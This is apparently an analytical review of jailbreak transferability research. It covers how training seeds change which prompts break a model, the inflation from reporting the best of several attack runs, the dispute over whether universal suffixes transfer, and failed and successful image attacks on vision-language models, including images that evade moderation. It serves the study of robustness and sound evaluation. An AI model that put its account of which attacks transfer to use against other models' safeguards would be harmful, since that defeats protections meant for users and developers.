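They collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public collections. An automated judge identified refusals, and a model's vulnerability to a prompt is the share of its coherent responses that were not refusals. As in the study by Angell and colleagues, none of the prompts were built against these models, so the experiment measures shared failures rather than the transfer of a newly built attack.

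The comparison uses three kinds of model pair. "MZ twins", named after monozygotic (identical) twins, come from the same pretraining run and differ only in the post-training seed. Same-recipe pairs share a data recipe but have different pretraining seeds. Cross-recipe pairs differ in both data recipe and pretraining run.

| Measure | Twins | Same recipe | Different recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of vulnerability over prompts | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
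| Transfer ratio | 0.994 | 0.931 | 0.919 |
| A prompt that breaks one model at least 9 times in 10 does the same to the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| A lead of 10 to 20 points between two attack templates reverses | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

The correlations include a correction for noise. With only 20 responses per prompt, even two identical models would get slightly different vulnerabilities, which would lower the correlation between them. If $r$ is the observed correlation, and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ measure how consistently each model's results repeat when the experimenter splits its responses into halves, then the corrected correlation is

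$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a \rho_b}}$$

Most of the drop in correlation comes with the new pretraining run. Changing the data recipe as well lowers it by only another 0.03. The order was the same for all 25 data recipes. The gap between twins and same-recipe pairs was similar in models of 150 million and 300 million parameters, and in models with different safety data.

### High average transfer with different weaknesses

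The transfer ratio seems more reassuring than the correlation. Chang and colleagues calculated it by taking the tenth of prompts that broke the first model most often (322 prompts) and dividing the second model's average vulnerability on them by the first model's. They picked the prompts using half of the first model's responses and measured its vulnerability on the other half, so that prompts that had broken it often by chance would not inflate its score. A ratio of 1 means that the prompts work as often on the second model as on the first, and 0.931 means that they work about 7% less often.

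A ratio of 0.93 could mean that every prompt became 7% less effective, or that 7% of the prompts stopped working and the rest were unaffected. The ratio would also be well above zero for unrelated models. According to the judge, prompts succeeded 52.8% of the time on average. If the best tenth succeeded 95% of the time on the first model (an invented figure) and did no better than average on the second, the ratio would still be about 0.56.

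The best prompts also tend to be strong against most models, whatever their seeds. Chang and colleagues tested this on 1,212 prompts that combine 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates. For each model, they estimated how effective each template was and how readily each request got past the model's refusals, then subtracted both to leave the effect of each particular combination. After this subtraction, the gap between the correlation for twins and the correlation for same-recipe pairs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The overall strengths of templates and requests are therefore much more consistent across pretraining runs than the effects of particular combinations.

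The result for prompts that work at least nine times in ten shows more of the individual differences, but it should be compared with the result for twins rather than with 100%, because even identical models would often disagree about borderline prompts. A prompt with a true success rate of exactly 90% would reach 18 successes in 20 responses only about 68% of the time. A new pretraining seed lowers the figure from 75.0% to 60.9%, and sampling noise does not explain that drop.

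The individual differences can also change which attack looks best. Of the 91 templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on its twin in 67% of pairs, but in only 27% of pairs when the second model came from another pretraining seed. Each template had between 5 and 24 prompts, so some of these changes are noise, but noise affects twins as well. Even when one template led another by more than 20 points, the lead reversed in 8.9% of same-recipe pairs and 0.05% of twins. These reversals came from a new run of the same recipe, whereas the rank reversals between CNNs and transformers came from large differences in architecture.

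The pattern of vulnerabilities was distinctive enough to identify the pretraining run. For each of the 75 runs, Chang and colleagues compared one twin's vulnerability pattern with those of 75 candidate models, one from each run. The closest match was the other twin all 75 times, and with a random set of 50 prompts it was still the other twin 98% of the time. The same kind of matching identified the data recipe of an unfamiliar pretraining run in only 24 of 50 cases.

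Overall vulnerability also varied among models trained with the same recipe. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in overall vulnerability, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. A single model typically lay 3.44 points from its recipe's long-run average, while the recipes themselves had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Comparing two data recipes with one model each would rank them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe. A shift of 3 or 4 points is small compared with the differences between many image classifiers, but it matters when the recipes are this similar.

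One weakness of the study is that its judge misses some refusals. After an audit of the judge's labels, Chang and colleagues lowered the average success rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. They also labelled 1,200 responses from four models themselves, and correlations were again higher between twins, by 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). The other main limit is that all 150 models have the same size, general architecture and post-training, so 0.779 is not an estimate for two unrelated commercial models. Nobody has repeated the experiment at the scale of commercial models.

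### The same seed does not give the same model

A seed determines a trained copy less exactly than its definition suggests. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, with identical starting parameters and data order. The vulnerabilities of the three resulting groups of models had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds of the same recipe and 0.985 for twins.

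Training twice from the same seed can produce different models, probably because graphics processors do not always produce exactly the same rounding errors, and tiny differences can grow during training. A researcher who publishes a seed but not the trained parameters has therefore not given others the model she tested. Sharing only the starting parameters, or only the data order, gave no detectable increase in correlation.

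### When even the average fails to transfer

In the image experiments by Ravikumar and colleagues, attacks usually kept much the same average success on a new copy of the target, but attacks on some transformers don't. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers to work out a simple numerical rule from 40 examples, each a list of 20 numbers with an answer, and apply it to a new list. The attacker changes the list in three of the examples so that the model gives a particular wrong answer.

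These attacks transferred well from one seed to another when the models had 3 or 6 layers. Transfer got progressively worse as the models got larger, although the copies solved ordinary problems about equally well. Anwar and colleagues suggest that larger copies may learn different methods for the same task, but note that their evidence is indirect and that the task is much simpler than those real language models perform.

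The result may also depend on how precise the attack must be. This one needs the second copy to produce the same number as the first, not just any wrong answer. Katzir and Elovici's results also suggest this, since their targeted attacks transferred less often than untargeted ones and their matches fell further after filtering. Model size alone does not explain the result in general, because in the jailbreak study the gap between twins and same-recipe pairs was no larger at 1 billion parameters than at 150 million.

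### Seed noise as a margin for comparisons

If two models trained from the same recipe give different results, a difference between recipes has to be larger than that to count as evidence about the recipes. *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and Akhil P, 2026) measthe seed difference for Laya, a model that reads a text and chooses among named options, by fine-tuning it twice with different seeds and testing both copies on 13 families of attacks. The attack success rates of the two copies differed by 1.1 points on average, and the paper treats any smaller difference between fine-tuned models as indistinguishable from seed noise.

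The principle is right, but a margin of 1.1 points is too small. If differences between seeds follow a bell curve and their average size is 1.1 points, seed noise alone would exceed that margin about 42% of the time. It would exceed a margin of about 2.7 points only 5% of the time. On one group of three attack families, the two seeds differed by 2.3 points (36.8% and 34.5%).

Two seeds also provide only one comparison between copies, however many attack families there are. If the second copy happened to resemble the first closely, all 13 differences would be too small. Both copies started from the same pretrained model, like the twins in the jailbreak study. A new pretraining run might change the results more.

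Khan and Akhil P's main findings would hold even if changing the training seed moved the results by several points. Training the model on examples of attacks lowered the success rate of unfamiliar injected sentences from 33.4% to 3.4%, far more than the seed is likely to explain. But two of their defences lowered it by 30.0 and 29.1 points, and a 0.9-point difference is too small to tell which is better.

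A ± sign in a table of transfer results can reflect repeated attacks rather than repeated training. *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) reports average success rates for attacks built on four architectures and tested on a fifth, with standard deviations between 0.01 and 1.37 points. These come from running the attack three times with different random seeds. Each target was a single trained network, and those for ImageNet were public downloads. Another run of the attack would therefore probably give a similar average on the same network, but the deviations don't measure how much the result would change on a second trained copy.

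In the same experiments on CIFAR-10, using four trained copies of each source architecture instead of one, with the same limit on each pixel value, raised the attack's success rate from 45.0% to 59.8% against VGG16 and from 87.0% to 96.5% against PreResNet110. An attack built on a single copy therefore seems to exploit some peculiarities of that copy, and using several copies steers it towards weaknesses they share.

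### What one copy per architecture can support

One trained copy is enough to support a claim about that copy, or to show that some transferable attack exists. If attackers or users will work with the same downloaded model, the effects of its seed are part of what the experimenter should test.

It can also be enough for a claim about trained models in general, provided that the experiment includes many architectures. Suppose success rates vary between recipes with variance $\sigma_R^2$ and between copies of one recipe with variance $\sigma_C^2$. With $k$ target recipes and $m$ copies of each, the variance of the average due to the choice of targets is

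$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{km}$$

With one copy of each, this variance becomes $(\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_C^2)/k$. The observed spread between targets reflects both parts, so the usual standard error already includes seed variation, with no need to measure it separately. If the standard deviation is 14 points between recipes and 2 points between copies, seven single-copy targets give a standard error of about 5.3 points. A second copy of each target would barely change it, while seven more architectures would lower it to 3.8.

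An experimenter with one trained copy of each model cannot attribute a difference between them to their architectures. In Mao and colleagues' results, VGG-16 led VGG-11 by about 8 points. If copies of those networks varied by 1.7 points, as the VGG11 pairs trained with SGD did, random variation in training would be unlikely to explain the gap. If they varied by 4.3 points, as the VGG11 pairs trained with Adam did, the difference between two copies would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, and a gap of 8 would not be unusual. The 1.7 and 4.3 figures come from smaller images and from transfer between copies of one network, so they only indicate the possible range.

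One trained copy is better evidence for a large gap than for a small one. In the results of Ravikumar and colleagues, one pair of copies from each recipe would almost always have shown that PGD examples transferred better between ResNet18s than between VGG11s. One copy is much weaker evidence that one attack narrowly beats another, because among the language models even leads of 10 to 20 points reversed in a quarter of same-recipe pairs. It is weakest as evidence of which inputs break a recipe, such as a set of jailbreaks found on one model, because a new training run can change which inputs work while leaving the average success rate almost the same.

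## Repeated attack runs and the reporting of the best one

Like training, many attacks involve random choices, so repeating one on the same source model with the same settings usually produces a different adversarial input. Each complete execution of an attack is called an attack run.

In image experiments, the attack builds a separate perturbation for each photograph, so much of the difference between runs averages out over 1,000 photographs. This is probably why Gubri and colleagues found standard deviations of at most 1.37 points between runs. Some attacks on language models produce a single suffix, a string of text that the attacker adds to the end of any harmful request. If a run produces a weak suffix, that suffix is weak for most requests and perhaps for most targets too. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that suffixes from the same attack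 vary in effectiveness, and that some are much more universal than others.

A single good run proves that an attack can produce an input that transfers, but whether it usually does depends on the share of runs that succeed. Suppose two in three runs produce a suffix that never works, and the rest produce one that works on 60% of requests. The average success rate is then 20%, the typical run scores 0%, and the best of a large batch scores 60%. If a paper reports only the 60%, a reader may mistake it for the attack's usual result.

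### How far the best run lies above the average

If the success rates of different runs follow a bell curve, the best of $k$ runs lies on average $e_k$ standard deviations above the mean, where

$$e_k = k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the bell curve's density at $x$, and $\Phi(x)^{k-1}$ is the probability that the other $k-1$ runs all fall below $x$. We multiply by $k$ because any of the runs could be the best. The last column of the table applies the formula to an invented attack whose runs average 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

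| Runs | Best run, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 35.6% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 38.5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 41.6% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 45.4% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 52.5% |

If an experimenter runs her own attack ten times and a rival's three times, and reports the best run of each, her attack would on average show a 7-point lead even if the two attacks were identical.

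This inflation comes from real differences between the suffixes. The best of ten will probably stay better than the others on new requests, whereas in the earlier example of ten equally good source models, the winner's lead was only measurement noise and disappeared on new images. Testing the best suffix on held-out requests therefore confirms that it works, but only further runs can show how well the attack usually works.

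If someone repeats the attack once, the new run beats the best of $k$ earlier runs with probability $1/(k+1)$, ignoring ties, because each of the $k+1$ runs is equally likely to be the highest. This holds whether or not the scores follow a bell curve. A researcher who correctly repeats the attack once will therefore fall short of a published best of three with probability $3/4$.

### Three suffixes and eleven targets

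The main dispute over attack runs began with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which reported that suffixes built on small open chat models also worked on many other models, including commercial ones.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" bases its main transfer results on three attack runs. Two used Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B as source models and differed only in the random seed. The third added two Guanaco models of the same sizes. Each run used 25 harmful requests and kept the one suffix that scored best on the source models. That choice uses no results from the target models, so it doesn't bias the measured transfer.

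Zou and colleagues tested the suffixes on 388 other requests. They name six open targets (Pythia-12B, Falcon-7B, ChatGLM-6B, MPT-7B, Llama-2-Chat-7B and Stable-Vicuna) and five commercial ones. With 388 requests, a success rate near 34% has a standard error of only 2.4 percentage points. But all the results depend on the same three runs, and testing a suffix on more targets does not show what a fourth run would have produced.

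For each open model, the text says the chart shows the highest of the three success rates, but the caption says it shows averages. If the text is right, each bar may come from a different suffix, and perhaps no single suffix did as well as the chart suggests. In the invented example, the mean is 30% and the standard deviation is 10 points. If the three suffixes' results on six targets are independent, picking the best suffix separately for each target gives an average of about 38.5%, compared with about 33.5% for the one suffix with the best overall average.

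The results for the commercial models are in a table, shown here without two of its rows.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

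The second row reports the better of two runs and the third row a single run, which favours the Vicuna suffixes. The suffix in the third row still did better on four of the five targets, by 35 points on Claude 1. Adding the Guanaco models might have caused this, but so might a lucky run, and a single run isn't enough to tell which. The difference between the two Vicuna suffixes would have given some idea of how much runs vary, but the table leaves out the worse one.

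The last row counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes works on it (the fourth combines the other three). This is the right measure for an attacker who can make four attempts, but it is not the success rate of any one suffix. The paper's overview gives success rates of 87.9% for GPT-3.5, 53.6% for GPT-4, 66% for PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude 2, and attributes them to examples built on the two Vicuna models. The PaLM-2 and Claude 2 figures come from the four-suffix measure. The better Vicuna suffix alone scored 31.7% on PaLM-2 and 0.0% on Claude 2.

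PaLM-2 also had more chances to fail, because Zou and colleagues collected eight responses from it for each attempt and counted a success if any was harmful. The GPT and Claude models gave one fixed response per attempt. If every request were equally likely to succeed, a 36.1% success rate over eight responses would require only about 5% of individual responses to be harmful. With four suffixes, the attacker gets up to 32 responses per request.

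None of this undermines the claim that a transferable suffix exists. PaLM-2 never complied with the bare requests, even with eight attempts at each, and the rise on GPT-3.5 is far too large to be chance variation among the requests. Zou and colleagues also wrote that transfer was pervasive "across the models we studied", which is a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. But the best result from three runs is weak evidence of how often a new run would succeed.

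### Thirteen models and three runs per source set

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested the broader claim on 13 open models. They used three sets of source models from the earlier paper: Vicuna-7B alone, the two Vicunas, and the two Vicunas with the two Guanacos. They ran the attack three times on each set and averaged the three results.

Meade, Patel and Reddy measured the net rise in harmful responses for each suffix, counting any fall as zero. The published version of their paper, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), also plots each run's result as a separate dot, so readers can see the spread and the best run as well as the average.

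Transfer was inconsistent. Suffixes from two of the three source sets had some effect on MPT-7B, and those from the two Vicuna-only sets also worked on Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B. But OpenChat-3.5 resisted, as did all six preference-trained models, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. Developers train such models for safety using comparisons between better and worse responses, and the other seven models had no such safety training. The mean rise was close to zero on all six preference-trained models, and the 2024 version gives it as exactly zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B and Starling-7B-β.

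Meade and colleagues also built suffixes on each of the six preference-trained models and on three pairs of them, again with three runs each, but these did not transfer consistently to other models either. Some runs failed even on their own source models. Two of the three suffixes built on Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B together drew no harmful responses from either model. With Llama2-13B as the only source, the average rise on that model was 4 percentage points. Two of those three runs also failed completely, so the third must have gained 12 points, or three of the 25 requests.

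The published version added two other attacks, each with two source sets and three runs per set, and reported the same inconsistency. It also softened the title and replaced the claim that the suffixes "are not universal" with the claim that they are "not consistently transferable".

### What the reproduction settles

Meade and colleagues say that their results do not contradict those of Zou and colleagues, some of which they reproduced. They ran the attack three times on the Vicuna and Guanaco models, with the original judge of success, the original run length and 388 held-out requests, and took the highest of the three success rates. Guanaco-7B, MPT-7B and the two Vicunas gave results similar to those in Zou and colleagues' 2023 paper, but Llama2-7B showed no transfer. The 2023 abstract lists Llama 2 among the models that the attack affects, but Meade and colleagues note that the paper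 reports no transfer results for Llama2-7B. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They reject the claim that the attack transfers reliably across models in general.

In their main experiment, however, Meade and colleagues had changed several things besides the models. They used more varied requests and had another language model judge the responses instead of checking for particular strings. They also ran the attack for about 1,730 steps on average instead of 500, and Zou and colleagues had warned that long runs can reduce transfer. Meade and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to their wider range of models. The reproduction supports this for Llama2-7B, where the suffixes failed even under the original settings, but it did not include the other five preference-trained models.

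Reporting averages instead of the best run cannot explain the failures on those models. Because no result can fall below zero, the highest of three results is at most three times their mean. If the mean rise is 1 point, the best run gained at most 3 points, and if the mean is exactly zero, all three runs gained nothing.

For one comparison, Meade and colleagues also took up to 21 source sets for each target and reported the one whose suffixes transferred best. This makes transfer to models without preference training look stronger than it is with a typical source set. But it strengthens the negative results, because even the best source set produced almost no transfer to Llama2-7B or Starling-7B-β.

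### Whether three runs are enough

Whether three runs are enough depends on which part of the negative claim they are meant to support. In two footnotes, Meade and colleagues call the attack unreliable if most runs fail to find a good suffix, and transfer inconsistent if suffixes from one source set fail on most other models. They do not rule out that some suffixes transfer to preference-trained models.

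Three runs on one source set are too few to show that most runs fail. If half of all runs succeeded, three in a row would fail one time in eight. The result for the two Llama 2 models is weaker still, because at that success rate at least two of three runs would fail half the time. To rule out a success rate of 50% or more at the usual 5% level, an experimenter needs five failures in a row, which would happen about 3% of the time if the true rate were 50%. If one run succeeds, she needs at least eight runs in total.

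The evidence is much stronger when the source sets are combined. The mean on Llama2-7B is exactly zero for all three sets, so all nine suffixes failed. If half of all runs succeeded, nine failures out of nine would happen about once in 500 experiments. The nine suffixes are not fully independent, since Vicuna-7B is in every source set and all of them used the same 25 requests, but they are reasonable evidence that suffixes from these sources usually fail on that model.

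The claim of inconsistency depends more on the choice of models than on the runs. Suffixes built on Vicuna-7B failed on at least seven of the 12 other models: the six preference-trained ones and OpenChat-3.5. That is a majority only because half of the 12 are preference-trained. If Meade and colleagues had included two models from each of the other families and only one from each preference-trained family, the suffixes might have transferred to most of them.

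It is also uncertain whether preference training explains the resistance. The six models come from only three families. Meade and colleagues also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with and without preference training, and both versions were similarly easy to attack directly. They suggest that the model's small size or limited training data may explain this result.

Three runs give the least information about models on which the attack partly worked. With a standard deviation of 15 points between runs, the 95% interval for an average of three is about ±37 points. A mean rise of 40 points on MPT-7B or Guanaco-7B, for instance, would be compatible with a true average rise anywhere from about 3 to 77 points. The experiment can therefore distinguish models that always resist the attack from models that sometimes don't, but it can't rank the models that sometimes don't.

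### When the best run is the right one to report

Other researchers have since found suffixes that work where these failed. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports high transfer to some closed commercial models with a modified version of the attack. It also gives results for the original version, which it says are from the best of 50 suffixes. The best one built on Llama-2 worked on 92% of harmful requests to Llama-2. Others among the 50 worked on 86% of requests to Mistral and 56% to Vicuna.

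These results and the failed runs on Llama 2 can both be true. If one run in ten produces a strong suffix, 50 runs will produce at least one more than 99% of the time, but three runs will do so only 27% of the time. The comparison is loose because a suffix in the later work could come from a single request instead of 25. Still, it shows how one group can conclude that an attack often fails and another that it is powerful, when both are describing the same distribution of runs.

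There is a good argument for reporting the best run in this case. A suffix is text, so once someone has found a strong one, anyone can copy it without repeating the 50 runs. A company that wants to know whether its model is vulnerable should care about the strongest suffix an attacker could find. An average over mostly useless suffixes would make the model look safer than it is.

The argument applies to an attacker who can recognise the strongest suffix. If finding it requires testing all 50 on the company's own model, the attacker has to send that model many queries, and the company may notice. If the attacker can test them only on other models, the suffix that does best there may be mediocre on the company's model. Its success rate would then lie between the average of the 50 and the best.

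A best result is also hard to interpret without the number of runs, because a 45% success rate means something very different as the best of ten runs than as the result of a single run. Meade and colleagues ask future researchers to report how effective an attack is "across an explicit number of runs" and over a diverse set of models. If a paper reports every run's success rate, readers can calculate both the average and the best.

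### A study that relied on borrowed suffixes

Researchers who mistake an attack's best result for its typical one can end up with an attack that hardly works. This happened to Ball and Panickssery (2024) in *Jailbreak steering generalization*, a LessWrong post about whether different kinds of jailbreak work through similar mechanisms inside a model. They needed examples of each kind, and they used existing suffixes instead of running the suffix attack on their own models.

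A reader, Jannes Elstner, noticed that suffixes succeeded on only about 3% of attempts against Vicuna-13B in the new study, compared with more than 95% in the paper by Zou and colleagues. He asked whether the new study defined success more strictly. Panickssery attributed the difference to the borrowed suffixes and said they had been "relying too much on the 'transferable' claim". They updated the post and the accompanying paper.

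Part of the gap may exist because the two studies measured different things. In the three runs behind Zou and colleagues' main transfer results, Vicuna-13B was always a source model, so a high success rate on it in those runs is not evidence of transfer. The new study also used Vicuna 1.5, which may not be the version that Zou and colleagues attacked. A suffix built on one version may transfer poorly to another of the same name and size.

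The accompanying paper is *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky, 2024), which lists Panickssery as Rimsky. Panickssery explained that the update keeps the borrowed suffixes as one kind of jailbreak and adds new suffixes, built separately for each prompt, as another.

The mistake did not overturn the study's main finding, as Panickssery reported that the results for the new suffixes looked consistent with those for other effective jailbreaks. But the researchers had to run another round of attacks and revise the study, and until then their results made suffixes look like a weak jailbreak on Vicuna-13B. A small pilot test would have revealed the problem. On 50 requests, a suffix with a 95% success rate should work about 47 times, and one with a 3% success rate once or twice.

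## What a failure to find transfer shows

Suppose an experimenter builds adversarial inputs on one model, tests them on 13 others, and fools none of them. She could draw any of three conclusions:

- This attack, built on this source, did not transfer to these 13 models.
- Attacks of this kind seldom transfer.
- No attack transfers between models like these.

Only the conclusion about the 13 models follows directly from her results, provided that the attack worked on its source and her test could have detected a success. To conclude that such attacks seldom transfer, she needs good samples of both targets and attacks. Meade and colleagues made this kind of claim about suffixes. No experiment can show that no attack transfers, because it would have to cover attacks that nobody has invented yet.

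### What zero successes rule out

Suppose the attack would work on a share $p$ of all the models the claim covers. If the $k$ targets are independent random draws from that population, the chance that every one of them resists is $(1-p)^k$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

| Targets tested, all resistant | The attack could still work on up to |
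|---|---|
| 3 | 63% of models |
| 5 | 45% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 40 | 7% |

After three failures, the attack might still work on more than half of all models. Testing more inputs per target gives stronger evidence for each failure, but it doesn't change $k$.

Related targets weaken the bound because they count as fewer than $k$ independent models. If 40 targets belong to five families whose members always succeed or fail together, the bound is 45%, as it would be for five models. Counting source-target pairs instead of targets overstates the number of independent models even more. Testing 30 sources on 40 targets gives 1,200 pairs, and the formula would then give a bound of 0.25%, even though there are still only 40 targets.

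Transfer is usually easier between similar models, so if an attack fails even on a target closely related to its source model, it will probably fail on less similar models too. The formula does not capture this inference, which relies on what researchers know about transfer.

The bound also applies only to the attack that the experimenter ran. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on the same 24 models that accept images and text. An earlier attack called COA succeeded on at most 1.8% of images on any model. An experimenter who had only COA, and who counted anything below 2% as a failure, would have recorded 24 failures and calculated a bound of 12%. The newest attack succeeded on at least 49% of images on every model. It used three source models and COA used one, but even with a single source the newer attack averaged 60% on six of the commercial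 models.

### Over 40 models and almost no transfer

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known failure to find transfer between vision-language models, which take text and an image and answer in text. The models in this study each join an image encoder to a language model through a small connecting network. Schaeffer and colleagues asked whether an image that jailbreaks one such model, whatever the harmful request, would also jailbreak others.

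They studied more than 40 open models, including 18 that they built by combining six language models with three image encoders or encoder combinations. They attacked 30 of the models one at a time, varying the starting image and the set of harmful requests. Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and helpful each reply was, and they compared each optimised image with its starting version.

Every image jailbroke the model it was built on but had little or no effect on any other, even models that shared an image encoder or a language model with the first. Schaeffer and colleagues then built images on three ensembles of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its ensemble on held-out requests, but none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

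The bound would be 7% for 40 independent targets, but most of these models come from one suite, Prismatic, and share many parts. If the language model alone determined whether an attack transferred, the 18 new models would count as six, and the bound would be 39%. For a claim that also covers commercial models, or models built without a separate connecting network, the whole suite might count as a single family, and failure on one family gives a bound of 95%.

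The experiment could also have missed weak transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues note that results on many of their models fluctuated by about 10 points even with no adversarial image, because the models' replies are partly random.

### Changing one part of the training at a time

If nothing had transferred, readers might suspect that the test could not detect transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked for transfer where it should be easiest. They compared models with the same image encoder, language model and initial connecting network, changing one aspect of the training at a time.

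In one comparison, the source model was trained on a basic dataset, and three target models were trained on the same dataset plus one or two others. An image built using the source model raised the targets' harmfulness ratings from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source.

In another, the targets were later versions of the source. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked a model after one pass through its training data, then tested the image on versions trained for 1.25 to 3 passes. Transfer weakened as training continued. After three passes, the rating was about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% without an attack.

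The last comparison changed the order of training. The source model's connecting network and language model were trained together, whereas the target's connecting network was first trained alone. The image did not transfer at all.

These comparisons make the negative result more informative. The partial successes show that the test could detect transfer between models, and the comparisons also narrow down what prevents it. Models that began identically stopped sharing a weakness after modest changes in training. Models from different developers differ in dozens of ways, so a failure of transfer between them doesn't show which difference matters.

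Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the way the connecting network passes image information to the language model plays a critical role in transfer. The evidence for this is weaker, because training the connecting network first also adds a stage of training, and the comparison of later versions had already shown that more training can remove most of the transfer.

They then used nine of these closely related models to test whether adding sources helps. They chose one as the target and built images on one, two or all eight of the others. Transfer improved with each increase. With eight sources, it came close to the highest possible rating on every target except the one that had trained its connecting network first. For the two-source attacks, they had picked the models closest to the target. The six added later were no closer, so the improvement from two sources to eight probably came from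 the number of sources. But an attacker would need eight near-copies of the target, and if the target is a commercial model, nobody outside the company that made it is likely to have them.

Schaeffer and colleagues write that they "do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs do not exist". They add that they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and that their findings might have been significantly different if they had optimised the images in another way. In the abstract they go further and suggest that vision-language models may be more robust to transfer attacks of this type than language models or image classifiers. That suggestion depends on whether their one method of building images was typical of what attackers could do.

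### The same models and a different attack

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares two authors with the 2024 study, tested whether the models resist transfer in general. The researchers used text suffixes instead of images on 16 models from the Prismatic suite. They built each suffix on two models and tested it on the other 14, with three random seeds. Success rates on the targets ranged from 0% to 100%, even for a single suffix. A general resistance to transfer in this suite therefore does not explain why the images failed.

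Gupta and colleagues propose an explanation based on a simple mathematical case. Two networks give the same output for every input, but the internal representation of one is a rotated version of the other's. An altered input harms both equally. A change made directly to the internal representation of one network can fail on the other, because the same numbers now point in a different direction. If the rotation is random and the representation has $H$ dimensions, then for the most damaging change of a given size the ratio

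$$R = \frac{\text{harm to the target}}{\text{harm to the source}}$$

averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{H}$. With 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, so the harm to the target is typically less than 2% of the harm to the source, and half the time the change pushes the target the other way.

They argue that an image affects the language model much as such an internal change would, because each model's connecting network translates images in its own way. Consistent with this, no two of the vision-language models they compared had similar representations of images just after the connecting network. They acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation and that they tested only models with a separate connecting network.

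If they are right, the 2024 result applies to images in models of this design, and it could change with the design or the attack. *FORCE* (2025) nevertheless describes the transferability of visual jailbreaks as "inherently limited". Its improved method still fell short of a practical attack on commercial models, but the failure of the available methods cannot establish that every possible method would be limited.

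### When two results conflict

Before treating a later success as a contradiction, a reader should check whether the two experiments had the same objective, success criterion and targets. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for a 2024 paper by Niu and colleagues, which had reported that image jailbreaks do transfer between vision-language models. Niu and colleagues counted any reply that did not begin with a listed refusal phrase as a success, even if it was nonsensical. They also gave no success rates without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent one of the paper's example requests to the same target without an image, they got almost the same reply. They were not sure what explained the disagreement, but these differences could account for much of it.

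In their 2026 report, Nie and colleagues measured something different from the experiment above, though the two results appear to conflict even more sharply. Their attack averaged 77.1% on 10 frontier commercial models and 81.7% on 14 others, with a range of 49.2% to 95.5%.

| | Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) | Nie and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Get the model to answer harmful requests | Get the model to describe a different, chosen image |
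| Use of each altered image | One image for all requests | One image for each pair of original and chosen pictures |
| Success | Reply rated both harmful and helpful | Descriptions of the altered and chosen images rated more than 0.5 similar, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Sources | One to eight vision-language models | Three CLIP models, which match images with captions |
| Targets | Open models, mostly from one suite | 24 commercial and open models from many developers |

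Nie and colleagues' objective is closer to a targeted attack on an image classifier, where researchers had found transfer years earlier. The model has to be wrong about what a picture shows, but it doesn't have to do anything it would normally refuse.

Their success criterion is also fairly lenient. The judge is told to give a score of 0.5 to 0.7 when two descriptions share a subject but differ in perspective or have missing details. Success rates fall as the threshold rises and approach zero for many models at the strictest settings. But chance cannot explain the results, since COA's success rate on the commercial models averaged 0.6% under the same criterion.

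One of their experiments comes closer to a safety failure. They altered unsafe pictures and asked two models to moderate them. The share detected fell from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. This is a serious weakness in a moderation service, but the models only misjudged what the pictures showed. The experiment doesn't show that an image can make either model comply with a harmful request.

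The two results are therefore compatible. Together they rule out the broad claim that vision-language models resist transferred image attacks, but not the narrower claim that image *jailbreaks* seldom transfer.

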